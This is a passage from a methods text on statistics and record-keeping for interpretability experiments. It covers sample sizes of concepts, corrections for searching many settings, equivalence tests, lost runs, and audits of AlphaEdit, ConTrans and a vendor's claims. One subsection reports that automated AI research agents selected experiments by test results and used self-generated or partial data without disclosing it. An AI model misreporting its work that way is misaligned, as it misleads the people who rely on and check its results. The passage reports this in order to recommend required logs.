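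Even 16 is optimistic, because five concepts give only a rough idea of how much concepts differ. Anglin therefore multiplies the number by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ comes from the t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of concepts. For five concepts, $t$ is 2.78, which reduces 16 to about 8. If 120 of the 200 answers succeed, the Wilson interval is 53–67% when the team treats the answers as independent, 36–80% with 16 answers and 28–85% with 8. In Anglin's simulations, with 5 to 50 people each writing several texts, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, but the correlation in those simulations was only about 0.1.

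*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on real evaluations. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded one model's score. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. It stayed below 95% because ten templates contain too little information about how templates differ.

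The correlation varies widely between datasets. It was about 0.74 for Qiu's templates but 0.034 for programming tasks grouped by software project, so the team can't assume 0.3. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly played games under the same conditions, and accounting for the grouping made the intervals for single models about four times wider.

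The unit to count depends on the claim. Prompts are the right unit for showing that one *desert* vector works in this recipient, and 40 of them may be enough. If the claim is that the method transfers concepts, each concept is one observation. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) ran 30 trials per condition but used a single scenario, and it warns against using its intervals to draw conclusions about other scenarios.

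Comparisons between models need the same care. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 pairs. A sign test would give p = 0.006 if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because they involve only three models and two concepts.

### The best of 96 settings

A recipient with 32 layers and three steering strengths offers 96 settings. If the transplant does nothing and the 96 tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is

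$$1-0.95^{96}=0.993.$$

The team should expect about five such results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the famous salmon result to the error of testing many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. To reach that threshold with a sign test, the team would need at least 12 concepts, all moving the right way. The correction is stricter than necessary because results from neighbouring layers are correlated.

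A better approach is to repeat the whole search on data without the effect, as Gröger and colleagues did for pairs of layers. For each concept and setting, the team subtracts the score of a random vector drawn for that concept from the transplant's score. It averages these differences over the concepts for each setting and records the best of the 96 averages. Then it tosses a coin for each concept and, on heads, reverses the sign of all 96 of that concept's differences. It repeats the coin tosses many times, recalculating the averages and recording the best one each time.

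If the transplanted vectors are no better than random ones, swapping the two labels for a concept makes no systematic difference. Reversing all 96 signs together also preserves the similarity between layers. This function does the calculation for a table `D` with one row per concept and one column per setting:

```python
def search_p(D, draws, rng):
    best = D.mean(axis=0).max()
    signs = rng.choice([-1, 1], size=(draws, len(D)))
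    null = (signs @ D / len(D)).max(axis=1)
    return (1 + (null >= best - 1e-12).sum()) / (draws + 1)
```

Suppose the best real setting averages 25 points, and 140 of 1,000 repetitions reach that average in at least one setting. The p-value is then 141/1,001, or 0.14, even if testing the winning setting alone would have given 0.01. Five concepts allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the true p-value can't fall below 1/32, no matter how many repetitions the program runs.

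When the team wants to know which of several settings work, not just whether the best one does, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method for 30 or more items. This method resamples the data in a way that allows for correlated tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) instead applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its primary tests and labels the others exploratory. The correction limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. That is reasonable for a long list of findings, but a claim that rests on one winning layer needs protection against even one false positive.

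Searching for the best setting adds little bias when each score is precise. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and chose the best layer and number of dimensions. They checked the scores with nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice on part of the data and scores it on the rest. The bias was 0.005 in one model and 0.026 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They had 817 questions, so their scores were far less noisy than averages over five concepts. The harbour team can avoid the correction by choosing its setting on validation concepts and testing it once on new ones.

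### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Suppose a transplant raises the share of successful stories by 10 points on average, and the measured effect has a standard deviation of 30 points across concepts. With nine concepts, the standard error is $30/\sqrt9$, or 10 points. A result is significant only if it is at least 19.6 points away from zero, so every significant result overstates the size of the true effect by a factor of at least 1.96.

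| Concepts | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17% | 25 points |
| 36 | 52% | 14 points |
| 100 | 92% | 10.5 points |

(The table assumes normally distributed averages and a known standard deviation.)

If journals and researchers mostly report significant results, readers will see an effect of about 25 points from studies with nine concepts, even if each study was done properly. A team that planned a replication to detect a 25-point effect would use about 12 concepts and detect the true effect only about one time in five. The failed replication might look like evidence against an effect that exists.

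Picking the best of many settings exaggerates the effect further. If each of 96 independent settings has a standard error of 10 points and none works, the best will still show an effect of about 25 points on average. *The Dead Salmons* describes a similar problem in neuroscience, where studies that did not keep their analysis steps independent reported correlations between brain and behaviour that were far too large.

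### When a non-detection supports absence

Suppose a team tests nine concepts and finds an average effect of 1 point. With a standard error of 10 points, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +21, so the transplant could be useless or quite effective. The test did not detect an effect, but this is only weak evidence that there is none.

To support a claim of no effect, the team needs an equivalence margin, the largest effect it would still consider negligible. If the margin is 10 points, the team runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above +10 and one to rule out effects below −10. Running both at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. With nine concepts, that interval runs from −15 to +17, so the team can't conclude that the average effect is negligible. With 100 concepts and the same average, the interval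 runs from −4 to +6, so the team can draw that conclusion.

Whether a result shows that an intervention is useless depends on the margin, the smallest gain that would matter. When Zhang and Xin added a small amount of mapped activations to Pythia-410M, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy was −0.4 to +1.3 points. That interval would justify calling the addition useless for the task if the margin had been set at 2 points beforehand, but not if it had been set at 1 point. A team should therefore set its margin before seeing the result, since it could always find a wide enough margin afterwards.

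A Bayesian analysis can express the same idea as a probability. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, defines a range of values that count as no effect and, for its null results, reports the probability that the effect falls within that range.

The average effect can be near zero even when the transplant has large effects on individual concepts. If it helps half the concepts and harms the other half, the average passes the equivalence test, so the team should also report the result for each concept.

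### Choosing the number of concepts

A team first lists the concepts its claim covers, such as common concrete nouns, and samples from that list at random. If it instead picks concepts that seem easy to steer, a larger sample won't make the result apply to the rest.

Next it chooses $\delta$, the smallest effect that would matter. For the harbour team this might be 20 points, if a weaker vector would be useless for steering stories. The published effect is a poor choice for $\delta$ because it may be exaggerated.

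The team then uses a pilot study or earlier results to estimate the spread between concepts, leaving out any concepts that will be in the final test. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for a pilot. Qiu's predictions of the increase in standard deviation due to grouping were mostly within 16% of the measured value with 15 source questions, but up to 38% too low with six.

Suppose the pilot shows that the true effects have a standard deviation of 27.5 points. Writing 20 stories with the transplant and 20 with the random vector adds sampling noise of about 12 points for each concept, if the success rates are near 40% and 5%. The combined standard deviation is

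$$\sigma=\sqrt{27.5^2+12^2}=30\text{ points}.$$

Quadrupling the number of stories halves the noise to 6 points but lowers $\sigma$ only to 28, so the team should spend most of its effort on testing more concepts.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $\delta$ at the 5% level, the team needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2+2$$

concepts. Miller gives the same formula for comparing two models on the same questions, without the final 2, which allows for having to estimate $\sigma$ from few concepts. For an equivalence test with margin $\delta$, the two constants become 1.645 and 1.28, assuming that the true effect is zero.

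| Smallest effect that matters | Concepts needed to detect it | Concepts needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 10 | 11 |
| 20 points | 20 | 22 |
| 10 points | 73 | 80 |
| 5 points | 285 | 311 |

These numbers apply to one setting chosen in advance. If the team tests all 96 settings on the final concepts with a Bonferroni correction, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.47 and the team needs more than twice as many concepts. Samples of 10 or 11 are also below Arawjo's minimum of 15, so the team should use at least 15 even when it expects a large effect.

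With only five concepts, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 50 points or larger. A team that can't test more concepts should limit its claim to those five and use its prompts to measure each one well.

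## Logs, lost runs and independent reproduction

Planning the number of concepts and seeds helps only if the team can later show what happened in each run. The harbour team starts 12 runs of its transplant, each with a new seed and a new sample of words for fitting the map. A run succeeds if the held-out concepts appear in enough of the stories. A year later a reviewer asks for the results, and the team finds logs for only five runs, four of which succeeded.

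### Twelve runs started, five logged

Four of the five runs with logs succeeded, a rate of 80%. Any number of the other seven may have succeeded, so the rate over all 12 lies between 4/12 (33%) and 11/12 (92%). Predicting future runs adds sampling error, which widens the range to between 14% (the lower Wilson limit for 4 of 12) and 99% (the upper limit for 11 of 12).

The team can narrow this range only if it knows why the logs are missing. If a disk failure destroyed the logs of seven runs regardless of their results, the remaining five are a fair sample. The estimate stays at 80%. It is less precise, with a Wilson interval of 38–96%, but the loss hasn't biased it.

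Crashes are harder to judge because a run's result can affect whether it crashes. A vector that pushes the activations too far may cause a numerical error that ends the run, so the worst runs go missing from the results. If the claim is that the recipe works, such a crash counts as a failure, while a crash caused by someone restarting the machine is an accident.

If the team left out all seven runs because they had failed, the true rate is 33%. If instead a power cut ended four of them and the team dropped the other three because the stories contained no sand, four of the eight completed runs succeeded, or 50%.

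Failures can go missing without anyone acting dishonestly. Researchers tend to look for a bug after a disappointing run but not after a good one. If they find a bug, they discard that run, even though the good runs may contain the same bug. The remedy is to discard every run that used the faulty code.

### The best run and the only success

A paper that reports only its best run overstates how well the method usually performs. If runs differ only by normally distributed chance, the best of ten scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 scores 2.2 above. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's training runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so picking the best of ten would add about 6.8 points, slightly more than their largest effect.

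Reporting that a test succeeded, without saying how often the team tried, weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a test succeeds 80% of the time when the transplant works and 20% of the time when it doesn't. One success is then four times as likely if the transplant works, a likelihood ratio of 4. The ratio for "at least one success in five runs" is

$$\frac{1-0.2^5}{1-0.8^5}=\frac{0.9997}{0.6723}\approx1.5.$$

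For a reader who starts at even odds, success in a single planned run raises the probability that the transplant works to 80%, but a report that at least one of five runs succeeded raises it to only 60%.

A complete log restores the lost information. Each success multiplies the odds by 4 and each failure divides them by 4, so one success and four failures give a combined ratio of $4/4^4$, or 1/64. The five runs gave weak support to the transplant when the team mentioned only a success, but they are strong evidence against it once the failures are known.

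### Data available on request

Readers can ask the authors for missing material, but they seldom get it. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined articles published in 333 medical and biological journals in January 2019. In 1,792 of the articles, the authors had said they were willing to share their data. When asked, 254 replied and 122 (6.8% of the 1,792) sent the data. Gabelica and colleagues conclude that authors who say they will share their data do so no more often than authors who make no statement.

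Other medical studies found similar rates. In *Data sharing statements* (2025), researchers emailed 419 authors who had offered data on request. Of these, 137 replied and 43, about 10% of those contacted, were able or willing to share. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (2022), researchers obtained data for four of 130 trials. Five of the trial teams had offered data on request, but none of them answered.

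Patient confidentiality accounts for some of the refusals. Interpretability researchers may share more readily, since data such as stories about harbours involves no patients. But most of the medical authors never replied, and people in any field change addresses and lose files. A promise to provide logs later is therefore a poor substitute for publishing them with the paper.

### Experiments that AI agents run

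AI agents can now run experiments and write the paper, so software may select which runs a reader sees. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the answer could not be in the systems' training data.

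Both systems chose which experiments to report using a score that included test results, although neither trained on the test data. They favoured experiments with good test results even when the training or validation results were weak. This is the same error as using the test concepts to choose a layer. Both systems also sometimes generated their own data, or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper.

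Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. If half the papers were flawed, guessing would be right half the time, so the model barely beat guessing when it saw only the paper.

Newer agents may behave differently from these two. But the bias came from how the developers built the selection step, and a more capable language model would not remove it without a change to that step. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every paper from such a system.

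### A deleted model and a withdrawn claim

Chen and colleagues used AI agents to write and check experiment code for their study of fine-tuning, and they kept unusually full records. The records let them correct a published reading, though a few gaps limited the correction.

The withdrawn claim was that longer DPO training pushed more runs outside the rerun band. The problem appeared after submission, when a rebuild of the base model's graph gave a different result. The graphics card could have caused the difference, but so could a change in the code, the libraries or the data, random variation, or the passage of time.

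The job records showed which GPU had built each graph. The graphs that failed to rebuild all came from an L40S or an A100, and those that rebuilt exactly all came from an H100 or an H200. One of the failures was an A100 graph made a month after the others, which ruled out the date as the cause. Two builds within one job were identical, which ruled out random variation in a fixed set-up. The code, libraries, data and weights had not changed.

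Chen and colleagues wrote down this diagnosis, and how they would interpret each possible outcome, before running it. Because they had also kept the old graphs and the DPO models, they could check the original counts from the files and rebuild the graphs on one type of card without retraining anything.

Chen and colleagues could not do this for one of the six GRPO runs, because its model no longer exists. In the original analysis, one of the six runs fell just outside the band. With the five surviving runs on one type of card, none falls outside it. Nobody can now find out what a corrected analysis of all six would have shown. The loss does little harm here, since they claim only that they detected no GRPO effect. It did, though, stop them from running a further comparison planned for all six, and they report the five-run version as description only.

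Missing records also weakened the team's check that the models had learned the task. All the models answered the same 100 questions, so the natural comparison was question by question, but the team had kept only overall scores for some models and had to compare averages. The estimated gain from SFT was 11 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to +24, so it is unclear whether SFT helped at all. Saving 100 right-or-wrong results per model would have taken almost no space and might have answered that question.

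Stored files also revealed a mislabelled number. An earlier draft reported that feature connections are more concentrated in larger models, with the top 1% of features receiving 51.1% of the connection weight in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 84.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one. The 51.1% came from the much smaller Pythia-70m, and the two percentages used different definitions of the top 1%. With the same definition for both the 1.7-billion and 8-billion models, the figures are 71.1% and 84.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining rise to the larger model's dictionary, which has twice as many features and therefore twice as many in its top 1%.

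### Repeating AlphaEdit

To protect other knowledge, AlphaEdit takes the keys of a sample of facts as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. It multiplies each weight change $\Delta$ by a matrix $P$ that removes every direction these keys use, so $PK_0=0$ and

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0.$$

The edited matrix therefore returns the same values as before for those keys. The guarantee covers only the sample of facts used to compute $P$.

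Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, ran the published code on the three models from the original paper, with 2,000 edits per model in batches of 100. Their CounterFact results, with the original figure first in each cell, were:

| Score | Llama3-8B | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 98.90 / 99.25 | 99.50 / 99.50 | 99.75 / 99.80 |
| Generalization | 94.22 / 93.40 | 93.95 / 94.60 | 96.38 / 96.05 |
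| Specificity | 67.88 / 68.96 | 66.39 / 66.05 | 75.48 / 75.70 |
| Fluency | 622.5 / 569.5 | 597.9 / 547.0 | 618.5 / 522.5 |
| Consistency | 32.4 / 3.4 | 39.4 / 2.6 | 42.1 / 15.4 |

The repetition reproduced the three scores that compare probabilities. It also reproduced the ZsRE scores, none of which differed by more than about two points. This is good evidence that the published code produces the published numbers. The repetition used the same code, data and order of edits, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change with other facts or another order.

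The two scores that require the model to write did not match the original. Fluency, which measures the variety of words in the text, was 8 to 15% lower. Suresh and Hariharan describe consistency, which compares the text with a reference, as roughly 3 to 10 times lower, though for GPT2-XL the gap is a factor of 15.

The low consistency scores may be partly due to the code that generates text, which appears to mishandle batches of prompts with different lengths. The unedited models scored only 3.6, 2.9 and 14.9, close to the edited ones, so editing alone can't explain the low scores. When Suresh and Hariharan switched to a standard text generator and gave it one prompt at a time, the unedited models' scores moved closer to the original paper's values, but the edited models still scored low and wrote incoherent text. Either another fault remains in the code or the edits damage the models' writing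 in a way that the probability scores miss. Publishing the text behind the original scores would help show which explanation is right, because anyone could check whether those edited models wrote coherent sentences.

The extension to newer models gave mixed results. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 92 to 100% on two small Llama 3.2 models and on Qwen2.5-3B, but only 45% on Gemma2-2B and 49% on Phi3-3.8B. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma2 and Phi3 are built in ways that break AlphaEdit's assumptions. Their first result for Gemma2 was even worse, partly because of a faulty measurement, but the method still failed after they corrected it.

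The Phi3 result is less informative. Before any edit, the model preferred the false answer in 46% of cases, compared with 8 to 22% for the other models, and it gave Paris and Berlin about the same probability on a test prompt. Suresh and Hariharan consider the scoring sound, but a working model of this size should do better. A fault in loading or scoring the model therefore seems at least as likely as a failure of AlphaEdit.

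They also made up to 10,000 edits, well beyond the 3,000 in the original paper:

| Efficacy after | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3-8B | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 edits | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 edits | 48.2% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 48.3% |
| 10,000 edits | 47.5% | 69.4% | 48.5% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that AlphaEdit's protection breaks down at around 5,000 edits. Other tests support this for Llama3-8B, whose score on reading-comprehension questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by the end.

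GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe. The edits are cumulative, so the 10,000 include the first 5,000. Only about 217 of the 10,000 failed. Even if all 217 were among the first 5,000, about 95.7% of those would have worked at the end, compared with 48.3% at the halfway point. The next 5,000 edits would have had to restore more than 2,300 failed ones. A simpler explanation is that the 5,000-edit measurement was faulty or that the halfway model came from a different run. All four models also scored close to 50% at that point, which either a scoring fault or ruined models could produce.

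Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. With a log of runs, readers could check whether both figures come from the same sequence of edits, and with saved outputs they could score the halfway model again. Suresh and Hariharan plan to release their code once the paper is accepted.

### The minimum record

A small set of files would have answered most of the questions above:

| Record | Contents | Question it helps to answer |
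|---|---|---|
| List of runs | An entry for every run, written before it starts | How many attempts produced this result? |
| Configuration | All settings, with exact versions of the models and data | Did two runs differ in anything else? |
| Seeds | Each seed and the random choices it controls | What did the reruns vary? |
| Code version | The commit, any later changes and the library versions | Did a bug affect this run? |
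| Hardware | The graphics card and its driver | Could rounding explain a difference? |
| Raw outputs | Full text and the score of each item, without rounding | Would another scoring rule change the result? |
| Exclusions | The run, the reason and the date of the decision | Did failures disappear? |
| Dated plan | The main measure, number of runs and rules for crashes | Did the team choose its rules after seeing the results? |

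The order of writing matters most for the list of runs. If the program adds an entry only when a run finishes, crashed runs leave no trace. This code writes one at the start:

```python
import json, subprocess, time, uuid

def git(*args):
    return subprocess.check_output(["git", *args], text=True)

def log(entry, path="../runs.jsonl"):
    with open(path, "a") as f:
        f.write(json.dumps({"time": time.time(), **entry}) + "\n")

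def start(config):
    run = uuid.uuid4().hex
    log({"run": run, "event": "start", "config": config,
         "commit": git("rev-parse", "HEAD"),
         "changes": git("diff", "HEAD")})
    return run
```

When the run ends, the program calls `log` again with the same identifier and the result. An entry with a start and no end is a lost run, and the team can add the reason while they still remember it. The "changes" field records uncommitted edits to existing files, but not new files.

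*BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that automatically keeps part of this record for edits to weights. The researcher describes an edit in a short plan that names the input model, the operations and the output. The tool can also write out the exact operations it carried out, including any tried interactively. This log shows how to get from the input model to the output, but not how the researcher arrived at the numbers in the edit or how many other edits failed. Since the plan identifies the input by its file path, the team should also store a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, in case someone replaces the file.

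Limited storage can justify deleting some models, but not everything. A copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes, while a rotation in 4,000 dimensions takes 64 megabytes and a concept vector takes 16 kilobytes. If the donor and recipient are public, the team needs to keep only a record of their exact versions, the map, the vectors and the stories. When Chen and colleagues deleted some fully fine-tuned models, they kept the graphs and the checksums. A checksum can confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but it can't restore a lost model.

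### What a dated plan can do

Pre-registration means fixing a dated plan before seeing the results. Readers can then spot selective reporting by comparing the planned analyses with the published ones. Chen and colleagues committed their plans to a version-controlled folder, in one case three seconds before the job started. The length of the gap doesn't matter as long as the plan came first, but anyone can change the date of a private commit. Depositing a copy with an outside registry solves that problem.

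A useful plan also covers what might go wrong. Chen and colleagues planned to compare four GRPO runs at 300 training steps, but one run did not reach 300. As their plan specified for that case, they reported three runs and did not claim that the models were equivalent.

A team can follow its plan exactly and still test the wrong thing. For DPO, Chen and colleagues needed pairs of a correct and an incorrect function call, but the plan required only that the two texts differ. All 900 pairs met that condition, yet every "incorrect" text was the model thinking aloud, not a function call. Training on these pairs would have taught the model to stop thinking aloud, whether or not it improved accuracy. The team rebuilt the set, which left 398 usable pairs, and recorded the change before training any DPO model. Changing a plan is legitimate if the team dates the change, explains it and makes it before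 seeing the outcome.

### When the logs are gone

Other records often survive. The computing cluster may have a list of jobs, invoices show how many hours the team paid for, and old scripts contain settings. Chen and colleagues used job scripts to recover which model had produced each of 23 graphs. They left the model field blank for the remaining older graphs.

If the harbour team can recover only the number of runs, it should report that the success rate is between 33% and 92%. It should also state that the transplant worked in more than half of the 12 runs only if at least three of the seven missing runs succeeded, so that readers can judge whether that is likely.

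When the number of runs is unknown, a reader can still estimate how many hidden attempts would explain the result. If a useless edit passes a test with probability $p$, it has an even chance of passing at least once in about $0.69/p$ independent attempts. That is 14 attempts for a p-value of 0.05 and about 690 for 0.001. A team could easily have tried adding a vector 14 times, but is very unlikely to have tried fine-tuning a large model 690 times.

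Surviving files can support a narrower claim. If the team still has one working *desert* vector and the recipient model is public, anyone can generate new stories and check the effect with fresh controls. This can show that the vector works in that model, but not how often the method works, because nobody knows how many vectors failed before it.

The team needs new runs to support a claim about the success rate. It should decide in advance how many to do, log all of them and report them separately from the five old runs, which may have survived because they went well.

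## Auditing a published claim

A reviewer usually has the paper and perhaps some code, but not the team's logs. An audit can therefore start with checks that need only the paper and end by seeking the missing runs, which usually means writing to the authors.

### Seven questions and three grades

A result is exploratory if it justifies a closer look but chance, selection or overfitting could still explain it. It is supported if the team's own data make those explanations unlikely. It is established when a second team reproduces it independently.

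| Question | Exploratory | Supported | Established |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | Names the models and the measure | Main measure fixed in advance, claim no wider than the measure | Second team confirms the same claim |
| What would noise score? | Unedited model's score and the guessing rate | Beats the same procedure run on shuffled or random data | Second team's result beats its own null |
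| What did the team hold out? | New prompts | New concepts, unused in fitting and tuning | New concepts that the second team chose |
| Which control edits did it run? | One random edit of equal size | At least 19 matched random edits and several unrelated concepts | Second team repeats them on its own edits |
| What varied between runs? | Nothing, and the authors say so | Every random choice the claim covers | Code, data samples and hardware too |
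| How many independent items? | A handful, each reported | Enough to rule out effects too small to matter | Enough in the second study as well |
| Which runs are missing? | Authors estimate how many they tried | Full list, and the result survives the worst case for lost runs | Both teams publish their lists |

A claim gets the grade of its lowest answer, because a single alternative explanation that hasn't been ruled out can account for the result. A transplant tested on 200 held-out concepts without any random control is still exploratory. Some questions don't apply to every claim, so authors can often reach a higher grade by making a narrower claim.

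Suresh and Hariharan ran the original AlphaEdit code on the original data. A rerun like this checks the computation but doesn't count as independent reproduction.

Independent items are easy to overcount. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* reports that Agarwal tested steering on all 20 ordered pairs of five models, but the significance test had only four degrees of freedom, which corresponds to five independent units. Counting five units rather than 20 is correct, and it explains why a lead of a few points was not significant.

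### ConTrans and the honesty vector

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CONTRANS*, tried to give large language models the values of smaller ones that had already been aligned, meaning trained towards human values. They published the work at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025.

For honesty, they asked a donor model with 7 billion weights questions while telling it to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. In each layer, the concept vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations at the last token. They fitted a linear map from donor to recipient by least squares on 2,000 items from a Wikipedia dataset, then added the mapped vector to the recipient's residual stream.

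The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The recipient doesn't write anything. A program scores the listed answers and picks the one the model finds most probable. These are the percentages of correct choices for recipients that had not had alignment training:

| Recipient | Unedited | Vector from untuned 7B donor | Vector from tuned 7B donor | Vector from recipient's own tuned version |
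|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 19.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 17.9 | 25.1 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| Code LLaMA 13B | 17.3 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 17.4 | 28.0 | 31.8 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 22.1 | 32.6 | 33.9 | 28.0 |
| Code LLaMA 70B | 19.6 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 26.2 |

Dong and colleagues claim that models given the transplant are more truthful than instruction-tuned models. This held for the two 70B recipients that have a tuned version, but for none of the 13B models, where the best result was a tie. The claim also covers only choosing among given answers, not writing truthful ones.

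*Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on the language model Gopher, puts random guessing on this version of TruthfulQA at 22.6%. All six recipients start below that, because the questions make false answers attractive. An edit that only scrambled a model's preferences could therefore raise its score. For LLaMA 2 13B, a rise to the guessing rate would account for 4.7 of the 18.6 points gained. Uniform guessing would not explain the other 13.9, but a scrambled model may not guess uniformly. It might favour short answers, for example, so only a test with random vectors can show what an edit of this size does.

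Comparison with the guessing rate most weakens the claim that honesty transfers between model families. LLaMA-7B scored 17.6% without an edit, 21.4% with a vector from Mistral-7B and 23.4% with one from Gemma-7B. With 817 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither edited score is distinguishable from guessing. Dong and colleagues attribute the weak effect to differences in pretraining data. Vectors from three donors based on LLaMA 2 raised LLaMA-7B's score to between 25.1% and 30.2%.

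The map meets a basic held-out requirement because Dong and colleagues fitted it on text not specifically about honesty. The vector does not, because they made it from TruthfulQA's questions, though without the answers. They also made an honesty vector from general facts written by GPT-4. With that vector, LLaMA 2 13B gained 3.9 points instead of 18.6, and LLaMA 2 70B gained 3.0 instead of 11.8. At 21.8%, the 13B model was still slightly below the guessing rate. Some of the drop may have occurred because the facts are statements and the test consists of questions. Making the vector from half the test questions and testing it on the other half would separate this effect from the effect of reusing the test questions.

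The paper reports no random-vector or random-map baseline. This is a serious gap, because *Atlas-Alignment* reports weak and inconsistent gains from maps fitted by linear regression, the type ConTrans uses. In the same tests, a rotation came within 5.6 points of the recipient's own vectors on the faithfulness score.

The paper includes comparisons that serve as partial controls. A vector from an untuned donor comes from the same questions and goes through the same map, so the difference between the two donor columns shows what the donor's alignment training adds. It adds 6 to 11 points in the 13B recipients but only 1.3 to 3.8 in the larger ones. The evidence that large models gain from a small model's alignment training is therefore much weaker than the overall gains suggest.

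The recipient's own vector should set a rough upper limit on the transplant's effect, yet the transplant exceeded it in four of five cases. In three tuned 13B recipients, the model's own tuned vector lowered the score by 3.5 to 13.2 points, while the small donor's vector raised it by 2.1 to 5.4. Dong and colleagues used the same multiplier for every honesty vector, and the vectors may have had different lengths, so some interventions may have been too strong. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would test this.

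Their evidence for emotions is better. When they added a happiness vector from another model, "anger" and "fear" were among the ten tokens whose probability fell most across 400 sentences. The fear vector made "terror" more probable and "happiness" less probable. Adding any vector makes some tokens more probable, but not necessarily the right ones. The lists of most-changed tokens also include odd ones, such as "Crow" and "Eastern" for happiness. In a separate test with five sizes of Pythia, vectors from the two smallest models did not improve the larger ones. Those small models barely distinguish the emotions, so the map alone evidently doesn't produce the effect.

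The paper reports no confidence intervals and no repeats with other Wikipedia samples. Sampling error over 817 questions is too small to explain gains of 12 to 19 points, but the questions all test one concept. The study covers eight concepts: six emotions, honesty and fairness. The six recipients in the table come from only four pretraining runs, because Code LLaMA is LLaMA 2 with further training on code.

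Dong and colleagues set the strength to 1 in all the honesty tests and chose it on separate validation examples for the fairness tests, which left less room to report only favorable runs. They also tried fitting the map by gradient descent but preferred least squares because it generally did better. They do not say which data they used for that comparison.

The fairness vector cut LLaMA 2 70B's toxic responses from 90.6% to 39.9%, but perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, stayed at 11.85. In the other two large models, perplexity changed by at most 0.01. The edit may hardly affect ordinary text, or the program may not have applied it during the perplexity measurement, so the logs are worth checking.

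Other teams can check most of this by rebuilding the method without the original code, because the paper includes the prompts and the formula for the map, and the models and datasets are available to researchers. Huang and colleagues later found that vectors from smaller models could steer larger ones through a similar linear map. This makes ConTrans more plausible, but they didn't repeat the honesty test.

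The honesty result is exploratory by the table's standards. The transplanted vector probably changes the choices of related models, since the effect is large in all six, but it is unclear how much of that change reflects honesty. The honesty scores don't support any claim of transfer between model families.

### Model Surgery and its 91.7%

Model Surgery's promotional web page, *Transplant Knowledge. Not Weights*, offers early access to a tool that supposedly moves any capability from one model to another without retraining. The company claims 91.7% alignment after the transplant, Procrustes quality of about 100% at every layer, and 143 of 143 tests passed.

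The audit can't get past the first question because the page doesn't define "alignment". If 91.7% is a success rate, it could be 11 out of 12, which has a 95% Wilson interval of 65 to 99%. If it is the cosine similarity between the edited activation and the transplanted vector, it may be circular, because adding any long enough vector would give the same figure. The company says an independent probe verifies the graft, but doesn't say what data the probe was trained on or how it responds to a random edit.

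The Procrustes score is very weak evidence, because random vectors also reach nearly 100% when there are few items relative to dimensions. The page doesn't report the number of items or a score for shuffled pairs.

It also omits held-out concepts, random edits, unrelated concepts, the unedited model's score, repeated runs, and a list of attempts. The company describes a scan for "concept collisions", but the scan takes place before the edit, so it can't replace measuring side effects afterwards.

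The published formula is incomplete too. Model Surgery writes the transplanted weight change as $R^\top\Delta R$, where $R$ is the rotation between the models and $\Delta$ the change in the donor. This requires both models to have the same width, but the page's example is GPT-2 and LLaMA, whose widths differ. A feed-forward matrix also connects the residual stream to a separate set of neurons, and rotating the residual stream doesn't match one model's neurons with the other's. The company may have solved both problems, but the page doesn't show how.

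Passing 143 software tests means that the program did what its programmers expected in 143 situations. That is useful for catching bugs, but the expected behaviour may have nothing to do with whether a transplant works. This test uses the `score` function from the section on chance alignment:

```python
def test_alignment():
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    X, Y = rng.standard_normal((2, 20, 768))
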